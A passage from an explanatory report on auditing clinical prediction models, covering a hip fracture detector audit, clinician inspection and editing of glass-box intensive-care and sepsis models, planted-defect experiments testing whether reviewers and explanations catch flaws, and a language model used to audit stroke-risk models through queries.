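Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, defined groups of fractures by location and by how far the broken pieces had moved apart. For each group, the team then compared the detector with the five radiologists.

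| Group | Radiologists' AUROC | Detector's AUROC | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.979 | 0.996 | 160 |
| Women | 0.967 | 0.994 | 240 |
| Under 40 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 53 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 63 |
| 61 to 80 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 59 |
| Over 80 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 225 |
| Pieces barely moved | 0.982 | 0.964 | 9 |
| Pieces slightly apart | 0.969 | 0.998 | 61 |
| Pieces moderately far apart | 0.990 | 1.000 | 56 |
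| Pieces severely displaced | 0.946 | 1.000 | 74 |
| Several fragments | 0.971 | 1.000 | 75 |
| Just below the head of the bone | 0.980 | 0.999 | 66 |
| Neck of the bone | 0.982 | 0.984 | 23 |
| Around the bony prominences below the neck | 0.958 | 0.999 | 105 |
| Further down the shaft | 0.968 | 0.970 | 6 |

The detector did worse than the radiologists only on fractures whose pieces had barely moved, and there were just nine of these, too few to support a firm conclusion. On its own, this table shows no clear weak spot in the detector.

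A radiologist reviewed the ten images that the detector had got wrong and found that several showed abnormal bones. The team then searched all 400 images for every hip with a severely deformed femoral head or with Paget's disease, which disturbs the normal renewal of bone and changes its texture, and found six. The detector had got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% for the whole set. By the paper's counts, two of these errors were missed fractures and one was a false alarm.

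Another of the ten errors was a missed fracture whose pieces had moved far apart, which a doctor would find easy to see. This is surprising because the table shows perfect scores for displaced fractures. The 0.62 threshold probably explains the miss. The 74 severe fractures and 200 healthy hips make 14,800 pairs, and the AUROC rounds to 1.000 if the detector ranks no more than seven of them wrongly. If the team calculated the score this way, the missed fracture fell below the threshold but still ranked above nearly all the healthy hips. A lower threshold might have caught it.

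The team also looked at saliency maps. The detector tended to focus on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which forms part of a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. It rarely seemed to use the outer edge, even where the bone was plainly broken. In the missed fracture, the pieces lined up so that the inner curve looked intact. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that this is why the detector missed it, but say that little can be concluded from one case. The audit's procedure could be used to test this explanation by altering images of displaced fractures until the curve looks intact and checking whether the scores drop. The paper does not describe such a test.

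The auditors recommended monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips and excluding those patients from the intended use if monitoring confirms the problem. They also recommended planning with the clinical teams how the detector would affect care. A new hospital would have to set its own threshold before using the detector. Oddly, the advice on deformed hips is about false alarms, although two of the three errors were missed fractures. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan, but a missed hip fracture can delay surgery, and such delays are associated with more deaths.

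Excluding patients works only if staff can recognise them before the detector reads the X-ray. A radiographer would probably notice a badly deformed hip, but might miss early Paget's disease. Liu and colleagues add that exclusions could create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care.

### What needed an audit, and what needed a clinician

The fall in sensitivity was found in the external validation, although the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a repost of an editorial, credits the audit with finding it. Any team can find such a problem by fixing the threshold in advance and reporting sensitivity and specificity as well as the AUROC. The audit contributed the findings about abnormal bones and the missed displaced fracture, and the doubts raised by the saliency maps. All of these came from a person looking at images,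 and the error review covered only ten images.

Three of the errors involved Paget's disease, which no column in the data recorded. Someone without medical training could have counted the errors but would have struggled to see what these three had in common.

A clinician also has to judge how much each error matters, which depends on how the hospital uses the detector. If a doctor looks at every X-ray, missing an obvious fracture is less dangerous, because the doctor will see it anyway. Missing a subtle fracture may do more harm if the doctor also overlooks it. If the hospital uses the detector to decide which X-rays can wait, a patient whose obvious fracture it misses may go untreated for hours.

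Doctors and detectors can catch some of each other's mistakes. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm aids in classifying hip fractures on radiographs* reports on another hip fracture model, whose errors were not significantly related to the number of experts needed to agree on an image, so the model apparently erred on different fractures from the ones people found difficult.

### Small groups and unasked questions

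The evidence on abnormal bones comes from only six hips, three of which the detector got wrong, so the true error rate for such patients could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The team also defined this group after seeing the errors, and people who study ten mistakes will often find something that three of them share. That weakens the evidence from a comparison with chance, in which six images picked at random from the 400 would include three or more errors only about 1 time in 5,000.

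Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that the aim of an audit is to discover possible dangers, not to prove them. That is fair as a reason to investigate, though weak grounds for excluding patients permanently. Liu and colleagues say that a larger sample should confirm any such finding. The team had one available, since the 400 images came from a validation set of 4,577. At the same rate, that set would contain about 70 abnormal hips, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 12 percentage points. (The real number is probably lower, because the patients in the smaller set were older.)

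An audit also depends on what the auditors think to look for and what the hospital recorded. One radiologist led the study, defined the fracture groups and reviewed the errors, and another reviewer might have grouped the images differently. The network's main developer was a co-author. The team had no data on race or ethnicity. It also had no record of scanner models, so it could not confirm or rule out the suspicion Badgeley and colleagues raised.

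Error review can also miss correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, which matters for most of the defects described so far. Liu and colleagues count such an answer as an error if the flawed reasoning is clear, but a reviewer who looks only at wrong answers will never see it. The pneumonia model correctly predicted that few patients with asthma would die in hospital, so the asthma patients who survived would not have been among its errors. An auditor could still have caught the problem at the mapping stage by asking what care those patients had received and what would happen if patients with low scores no longer received it.

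No trial has shown that audited models harm fewer patients. Oakden-Rayner's thesis calls labelling, subgroup tests and audits the only reliable methods currently available to compensate for the shortcomings of ordinary testing, a strong claim given that its support is largely worked examples. The thesis also says that these methods cannot replace clinical trials. The team planned a randomised trial of the hip detector, which could show whether the detector helps patients. To test whether the audit helps, researchers would have to compare hospitals that use a model with the audit's restrictions to hospitals that use it without them.

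## An intensive-care readmission model inspected and edited by clinicians

The hip fracture auditors could recommend a new threshold or exclude certain patients, but they could not remove a faulty part from the network. A glass-box model lets reviewers do this because its prediction is a sum of separate curves. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, had clinicians read every curve in a model and decide which ones to remove. Such inspections seem to be rare. The paper cites a review of 42 studies of explainable AI on health records, only three of which reported that human experts had confirmed the results.

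The model predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will have to return within three days. Patients who return tend to do worse, so a doctor might use the prediction to delay a discharge.

### From hospital records to 85 curves

The data covered 15,589 intensive-care stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany between 2006 and 2019. Within three days after 891 of these stays (5.7%), the patient either died or went back to intensive or intermediate care. The label also counted some planned returns, such as those after a scheduled operation. The researchers left out patients they could not follow for three days, including those who soon went home, so the training data included only people who stayed in the hospital.

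The model was an EBM, which cannot use a series of measurements directly. The researchers therefore reduced each series to 15 summaries: the median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over each of three periods before discharge. This turned 169 variables into 1,423 inputs, which were too many to inspect, so a program kept the 80 most important single-input curves and added five two-input terms.

The program made this selection before any clinician saw a curve. It dropped the patient's sex, the ward they came from and use of drugs that raise blood pressure, all known risk factors for readmission. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have dropped confounders that the inspection would otherwise have revealed.

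### Four hours of inspection

Three people inspected the model: a senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for, and a curve could have more than one.

| Problem | Curves affected | Curves removed with this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
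| Reflects how the data were produced | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

The reviewers found at least one problem in 33 of the 85 curves. They removed 18 of these and kept the other 15, because their rule was to remove a curve only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per curve.

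The clearest defect involved partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose longest time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team traced this to the way the hospital measured clotting in heart surgery patients before it changed the procedure in 2019. Because the pattern would not hold for new patients, the team removed all five curves based on this test. Someone with only medical knowledge might have questioned the dip in risk, but could not have explained it without knowing the hospital's own procedures.

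One two-input term combined age with the variability of base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance. It assigned a high risk to patients over 71.5 whose base excess varied a lot, and a slightly raised risk to those between 59.5 and 71.5 whose base excess varied little. The team could read the graph but could not work out what it meant for patients. They removed all five two-input terms for this reason.

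The third example is less convincing. Hematocrit is the share of the blood made up of red cells, and doctors expect risk to rise as it falls. In the model, risk was raised between about 25% and 28.5% but was below average just under that range. The team judged that this contradicted medical knowledge. (The paper shows the curve as an example of a removed one, but its full list of curves does not mark it as removed.)

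Blood transfusion might explain the pattern, as doctors often transfuse patients whose hematocrit falls to the low twenties. If so, the curve could be right for this model's purpose, because patients leaving intensive care have already had the transfusion, whereas the asthma patients could lose their treatment as a result of the prediction. The bump could also be chance, since the model had only 891 readmissions or deaths to learn from. Comparing transfused and untransfused patients in that range would help tell these explanations apart, but a three-minute discussion is too short for that.

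The team members reported that they invented explanations for curves without clear evidence and trusted the model more when a curve was hard to interpret.

### Accuracy before and after

| Version of the model | Curves and two-input terms | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,423 | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| Most important single inputs | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| Two-input terms added (the version inspected) | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
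| After inspection | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that inspection improved performance, which they take as a sign that the model will work better on new patients. The AUROC rose from 0.646 to 0.680, but it had been 0.681 before the program added the two-input terms. Removing those five terms probably accounts for the whole gain, and a developer could have found the problem by comparing scores with and without them. Removing the other 13 curves left the AUROC almost unchanged. It lowered the precision–recall area from 0.130 to 0.119, but that drop is well within the variation between repeated runs.

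The final model did about as well as gradient boosting, a black-box method that scored 0.665 and 0.123 with all 1,423 inputs. It did better than logistic regression, which scored 0.587 and 0.092. Still, it was not very accurate. At a threshold that caught half of the readmissions, only one in nine flagged patients would have returned or died.

The researchers ran the outside test on 19,108 stays from MIMIC-IV, the newest version of the Boston database. The EBM's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.772 for gradient boosting. However, they had retrained both models on the Boston data, which gave the EBM 66 new curves. The test therefore supports the choice of inputs and the method, but not the curves the Münster team had approved.

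### Changing part of a curve

Removing a curve also discards whatever it got right. GAM Changer, the program behind the hypothetical repair of the pneumonia model's age curve, lets a user change only part of one. According to *Interpretability, Then What?*, the user selects a stretch of the curve with the mouse and can then:

- drag it up or down;
- replace it with a straight line;
- level it with the value at either end;
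- make it only rise or only fall, with the smallest change that achieves this;
- set it to zero, so that it has no effect on the prediction.

The program also shows which patients an edit would affect. It compares the patients in the selected stretch with everyone else in the sample on all the other inputs, listing the largest differences first. If the user selects the oldest patients, for instance, sex appears near the top because most of them are women. After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all patients, the selected patients or a group such as women. It records every edit and lets the user add a reason. The user has to confirm all the edits before saving the model.

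A physician on the team used it on a sepsis model trained on records of 26,564 children. Three researchers watched by video and discussed each change before the physician made it.

| Input | What the model had learned | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks at about 96°F (35.6°C) | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
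| Temperature | Risk dips between 103 and 104°F (39.4 and 40°C) | Levelled | Doctors may delay sepsis treatment to see whether fever drugs work |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is over 21 breaths a minute below normal for the child's age | Levelled | No physiological explanation |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls when pressure is over 15 mmHg below normal for age | Raised to the level at 15 below | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |

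The physician also kept a flat stretch in the model's risk curve, where breathing rates were between 8 and 28 above normal. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and don't need sepsis treatment, so risk may not rise steadily with breathing rate as a simple view of sepsis would suggest. The physician therefore rejected a straight line and made the smallest change that stopped the risk from falling as the rate rose.

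The blood pressure edit is more debatable. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a pressure more than 20 below normal, and the team thought most such readings were errors. The edited model treats them as danger signs. That may be safer for an individual child, but it could also add false alarms, which had led Michigan to switch off its sepsis alerts when there were too many.

None of these edits could correct the label, which recorded whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, so a child whose sepsis went unnoticed counted as not having it. The dip between 103 and 104°F, for example, may have arisen because doctors were waiting to see the effect of fever drugs. If so, the model had correctly learned the doctors' habits, and the physician replaced those habits with a judgement about what the children needed.

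For the pneumonia model, a machine-learning researcher made the edits after discussing them with a physician. They smoothed the age curve as in the hypothetical repair, raised the predicted risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, and set the asthma term to zero. They called the asthma edit conservative because asthma may well raise the actual risk.

In 2022 the team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor how it performed there.

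### When a lower score does not mean a worse model

The edit for people over 100 lowered the pneumonia model's accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in a sample of 5,000. Both had survived, but the edited model classed them as likely to die. The edit could still be right because, as with asthma, the recorded outcomes may already reflect the benefit of special care, and a safer model would then score worse on them. The sample also came from the training data, which favours the curve the model originally learned.

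*Interpretability, Then What?* calls accuracy on training and test data "a secondary metric" and says that an edited model needs to be tested in its intended use. The program shows accuracy mainly to warn of accidents, such as an edit that ruins predictions for a whole group.

A test score can show whether an edit helped if the test data lack the defect. The Münster researchers trained their model on earlier years and tested it on the most recent data, so their test patients apparently came after the clotting test changed. Removing the five clotting curves should therefore have raised the AUROC, if it had any effect. The AUROC hardly moved, perhaps because those curves mattered little or because some of the other eight removals reduced accuracy. Testing each removal separately could show which explanation is right.

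No such data exist for the asthma term unless some hospital stops giving asthma patients extra care.

### Twelve doctors, eight curves

If editing depends on judgement, another team might make different edits. The Münster group had tested this before building the readmission model. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues showed 12 doctors from the same department eight graphs from a model of death in intensive care. A separate team had chosen four graphs that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

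The doctors could read the graphs, correctly judging 83% of yes-or-no statements about them, where guessing would give 50%. They also typically felt certain that they understood the graphs. But they agreed on which graphs they would keep in the model only about as often as expected by chance, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10).

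Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this to different standards. Some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched their knowledge. These doctors had no rule for deciding and no chance to discuss the question. The later team had both, so it may have been more consistent. Nobody has measured that, and according to the 2022 paper, a second team would probably often disagree with the first.

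People who agree about the cause of a pattern may still treat it differently. GAM Changer's developers asked seven data scientists to try the program on a loan model, which scored people with almost no debt as less likely to repay. Five found this plausible, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to keep the curve simple and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. The researchers had put that edit on a list of suggested tasks, so this is weak evidence of what the two would do at work, but it shows that someone can remove an effect they find plausible. The participant who wanted a simple curve also worried that, with such a program, "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

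It might help to limit edits to inputs whose effects experts understand. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, changes the learned curves only for inputs with physical effects that engineers understand. Doctors could likewise edit the curves for temperature or blood pressure, but few have firm expectations about how readmission risk should vary with the three-day trend in calcium.

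### Different methods, different curves

Reviewers may also be judging a curve whose shape comes from the fitting method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) used several methods to fit additive models to ten datasets. Four of the methods had average AUROCs within about 0.002 of each other but produced noticeably different curves.

One of the datasets was MIMIC-II, an early version of the Boston intensive-care database. The EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute them to doctors treating more aggressively at these thresholds. The dips also appeared with another method based on decision trees, but not with splines, which are smooth curves, or with a method that penalises jumps. A clinician who saw only the smooth curve would therefore have had no dips to question.

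But the dips may not all be real. Chang and colleagues also kept the patients' measurements but replaced their outcomes with simulated ones, generated from a smooth risk curve. The tree-based methods still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. An EBM can therefore show a sudden change at those two pressures where none exists, which weakens the case for a treatment effect there. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based methods overall, partly because the other methods miss sudden changes that are real. Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, is a co-author.

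Before editing a suspicious step, a reviewer could fit a model with a second method and compare the raw death rates on either side of the step. Agreement between the methods is reassuring, but if they disagree, the reviewer still doesn't know which one is right.

The fitting method can also affect whether a bias is visible. Chang and colleagues compared the usual EBM, which spreads an effect over many related inputs, with a version that relies on the few strongest. On data about criminal reoffending, the usual version showed an effect of race and the second showed almost none, but their overall errors differed by only 0.5%. The second version could still have picked up racial differences through other inputs. For the same reason, the Münster team's finding of no unfair curves is weak evidence that its model was fair. The model no longer used sex as an input, but it did use haemoglobin, which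 is normally higher in men.

### The cost of reading every curve

A four-hour review by three people takes little time compared with building the model, but review time grows with the number of curves. At three minutes each, the Münster model's original 1,423 curves would have taken 71 hours, and the 4,456 terms in Caruana's readmission model would take 223 hours. With all its inputs, the model in the 2020 study would have had 714 single-input curves and more than 254,000 two-input terms, which would take about six years to read full-time.

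Developers therefore have to shrink a model before anyone can inspect it, which can make it less accurate. In the 2020 study, cutting the model to 68 graphs lowered its AUROC from 0.872 to 0.850. In the readmission study, the area under the precision–recall curve, the researchers' main measure, fell from 0.151 with every input to 0.119 in the final model. Much of that drop came from shrinking the model, before the clinicians removed anything, though the figures vary enough between runs that some of the drop could be due to chance.

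Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians start by choosing inputs they understand. That should make the curves easier to judge, but it also leaves out inputs whose importance nobody suspects. The 2020 paper proposes retraining the model regularly, perhaps every month, and inspecting it again each time. This would catch changes like the one in the clotting test, but for a model the size of the Münster one it would take each team member about 48 hours a year.

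## Planted defects: how often reviewers find them

The Münster team found problems in 33 of its model's 85 curves, but nobody knows how many faulty curves it accepted. Assuming the 33 were really faulty, the team caught most of the faulty curves if there were 40 in all, but missed more than half if there were 70. The number of missed defects is also unknown in the other cases, because people write only about defects that someone found.

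Researchers can measure how often reviewers find defects by planting some without telling the reviewers. Because the researchers know which defects they planted, they can calculate the share found. If they also show reviewers a clean version of the model, they can count false alarms. But researchers can plant only defects they have thought of, and these may be larger or neater than the ones in real records.

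### Data scientists and a faulty income model

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of eleven data scientists at a large technology company a table from the 1994 US census, a finished model and a tool for examining it. The table lists people's age, education and job, and whether they earned more than $50,000. Six of the data scientists examined an EBM. The other five examined a black-box model through SHAP, a popular post hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

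The researchers built four faults into the data and covered two more problems with direct questions:

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate employers | 1 |
| Same information twice | Included education as both a category and a number | 3 |
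| Arbitrary bands | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model after seeing 20 of its errors | 8 |

Participants caught the four faults in the data in 11 of 44 chances (25%), even though any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further counted as noticing. They did better on the last two problems, probably because the questions nearly named them.

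The false ages resemble the oxygen ratio of 323.6 that developers had filled in for intensive-care patients. They made predicted income spike at 38. It takes no special training to doubt that income jumps at 38 and drops at 39, yet seven of the eleven participants raised no doubt, even though the researchers asked specifically about age and income. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Clinicians who read 85 curves aren't asked specifically about the faulty one.

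Kaur and colleagues then used the same models and tools in a survey of 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about as ready for use. Few in either group mentioned a suspicion, and about two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above neutral.

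People who used the EBM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and the manipulated charts made them more sceptical of the model. Several of the researchers, including Caruana, helped develop the EBM software, so they had a stake in that comparison. But the main result was unfavourable to their own tool, since for each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately explain what the score on its axis meant.

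Participants with more machine learning experience rated the model as less ready. The survey took about 44 minutes, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so a hospital team might do better.

### Heat maps and a planted hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in images. Their main example was a network that estimates a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of children in the pre-puberty stage. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

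To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the team added the tag to images the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the pre-puberty class, the team classed the network as faulty. For a clean network, the equivalent share had to stay below 10% for every shortcut.

The team tested three kinds of post hoc explanation:

- Heat maps are the saliency maps described earlier. The team tried four ways of making them.
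- Concept tests measure how strongly the prediction responds to something the user chooses, such as the wrist or a tag, and need example images of it.
- Training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When an image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the heat maps usually highlighted the tag. The hand X-ray maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from a clean network, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog photographs, maps from one of the four methods scored slightly higher for the clean network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

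A reviewer who sees a tag highlighted on a heat map therefore can't conclude that the network uses the tag. Swapping the tag between images, as the COVID-19 researchers did with left-right markers, would give stronger evidence.

Reviewers who don't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps of such images from faulty and clean networks, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. The maps did differ for hand X-rays, where three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale. But a real reviewer has no clean network to compare with, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

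*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common scale for comparing these explanations. But even if explanations from faulty and clean networks differ measurably, a person might not notice the difference or know what it means.

Concept tests gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. They detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but when the researchers tested only for medical concepts such as the wrist, the faulty network looked like the clean one. Neither heat maps nor concept tests reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. Training-image rankings could reveal a shortcut only if someone started from an image that contained it.

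Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings:

| What people saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
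|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the faulty model a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only predictions. The explanations lowered the rating, but a 3 is neutral and would not stop a hospital from using a model. People who saw training-image rankings also gave the clean model a 3. Only the group that had both a warning and concept tests rejected the faulty model.

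Altered images like those in the skin cancer audit can reveal cues that nobody has listed, but the experiment did not include any. Sourget and colleagues note that many methods for detecting bias in medical images target a single type, which must be known in advance.

### Biased advice in front of a patient

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who receive faulty advice. 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

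According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), each participant saw two cases without AI advice and then six with it. Three of those six came with deliberately biased predictions. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

Without advice, the participants' accuracy was about 73%. It changed as follows:

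| AI advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports most of these figures, and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the drop of about nine points. The heat maps for the biased models plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but helped clinicians regain only about two of the eleven points of accuracy they had lost.

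Biased advice did about four times as much harm as sound advice did good. If these effects held in practice, a model without heat maps would lose all its benefit once about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way.

The study measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many clinicians noticed the bias. A clinician might distrust a heat map and still be swayed by the prediction, or ignore it without realising anything was wrong with the prediction.

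The participants also had a different task from a reviewer's. They diagnosed one patient at a time, as they would on a ward, though there they would probably have less time. A reviewer can run the same model on several hundred patients before anyone uses it, sort the predictions by age and see the jump at 80. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients once a faulty model is in use, but not against having experts review the model beforehand.

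Heat maps may add little even when the AI's advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

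*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that engineers want to see a model's inner workings so they can debug it, while clinicians care more about whether its output makes medical sense. It gives the example of a model of death in intensive care, in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. Anyone who looked inside the model and saw that input would understand why, and would also see that the predictions could change if the hospital changed its visiting habits. A reviewer could not find a blurred background the same way, because it would not be named in a list of inputs.

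None of these experiments asked clinicians to search a medical model for planted defects before deployment. The closest evidence is the earlier Münster test, in which doctors agreed on which curves to keep only about as often as they would have by chance.

### A language model as auditor

Some researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as reviewers. In Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues' *LLMs understand glass-box models, discover surprises, and suggest repairs* (2023) and Bordt and colleagues' *Data science with LLMs and interpretable models* (2024), language models read the curves of an EBM. According to Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the language models described the curves, pointed out surprises and suggested repairs. The 2023 and 2024 work did not test whether the surprises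 held in new patients.

A black-box model has no curves to read, so an auditor has to send it invented patients and study the predictions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) found that earlier language models, given similar puzzles, often overlooked part of how a hidden system worked or proposed an overcomplicated explanation. Letting the models choose their own queries helped more with the oversights than with the overcomplication.

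Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, on models trained with data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, an EBM, boosted decision trees and a neural network) on the earlier patients, using 25 facts recorded when each patient joined the trial. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. They then made three faulty copies of each, for 32 models in all.

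They planted the flaws by changing the models' output:

new log-odds = original log-odds + δ

There were three kinds of flaw, each with its own rule for deciding whether a report matched it:

- Under-predicted group: δ was −1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. A matching report had to describe a shift of −0.5 or lower and largely the same group. The patients who belonged to both the planted and the reported group had to make up at least half of those who belonged to either.
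- Reversed risk factor: δ was minus twice the effect of a recognised risk factor, such as age. Subtracting the effect once would cancel it, and subtracting it twice makes the factor lower the risk by as much as it used to raise it. A matching report had to name that factor as having the wrong direction.
- Implausible step: δ was +1 or −1 above a certain value, such as a systolic blood pressure of 179. A matching report had to give the right input and direction, and a cut-off within 10% of the input's usual range.

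A shift of −1 is large. It would lower a 21.5% risk of death, the average among the later patients, to about 9%.

GPT-6 Astra could write and run code that sent invented patients to a model and received its log-odds. It could not see the patients' records, the model's weights or the layer that added the flaw. Liu and Yang checked its tool use for attempts to look inside the model and found none in these runs. The instructions did not mention planted flaws, but they asked for a list of problems and named the same three kinds. GPT-6 Astra audited each model in three separate runs, which typically took 16 minutes.

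The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those. Detection was the same across all three runs on each model, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one missed flaw was the smallest reversal, which involved a disorder of spatial perception in the logistic regression predicting death.

Liu and Yang wrote a simple program that found all 24 flaws. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of recognised risk factors, whereas the language model had to come up with these itself. A hospital that knows which flaws to look for may therefore be able to use an ordinary program. A language model would be more useful for finding flaws that nobody has named in advance, but this experiment did not test that.

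The experiment has other limits. It was reported in a preprint and used one language model and one public dataset, and the trial's results may have been in the language model's training data. The flaws were in the models' output, not in the patient records. A label that recorded the cost of care instead of the need for it would be hard to detect through queries alone, because the model's predictions could look medically sensible. Liu and Yang did not have clinicians audit the same models, so the 96% can't be compared with human performance.

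### Too many reported problems

In its 96 audits, the language model also reported 1,132 problems, most of them steps in a curve. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these against the models. They had decided before the audits that a reported step or group shift would pass only if it changed the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25, and that a risk factor reported as reversed would pass only if it lowered the predicted risk on average. Of the 1,089 reports checked, 655 (60%) failed.

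| Result of checking | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. Often these were small steps, especially in the EBMs and boosted trees, which predict in steps by design. But Liu and Yang chose the categories for failed reports after seeing the results, so the share in each category is less certain than the overall 60%.

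The language model listed more problems for clean models than for faulty ones, with an average of 17.3 per audit against 10.0. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those audits, and in 11 it was not present in the audited model.

Putting the worst problem first is less helpful when most models are sound. Suppose a hospital audits 100 models, 10 of which have a flaw like the planted ones, and the language model performs as it did here. The first item on its list would be the serious flaw for about 9 models, but for about 41 others it would be a problem the model doesn't have. A program can remove many of these false reports before a clinician reviews them by checking each one with further queries.

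Liu and Yang also asked the language model for relationships that a doctor would not expect, in case the models had learned something new about stroke. From the clean models, it proposed 601 that were not on the list of recognised risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each one in patients who had joined the trial later, and counted it as holding if it had the predicted direction and was statistically significant after adjustment for the other inputs. Of the 601, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Some of the rest may be real effects too small to detect in 7,578 patients.

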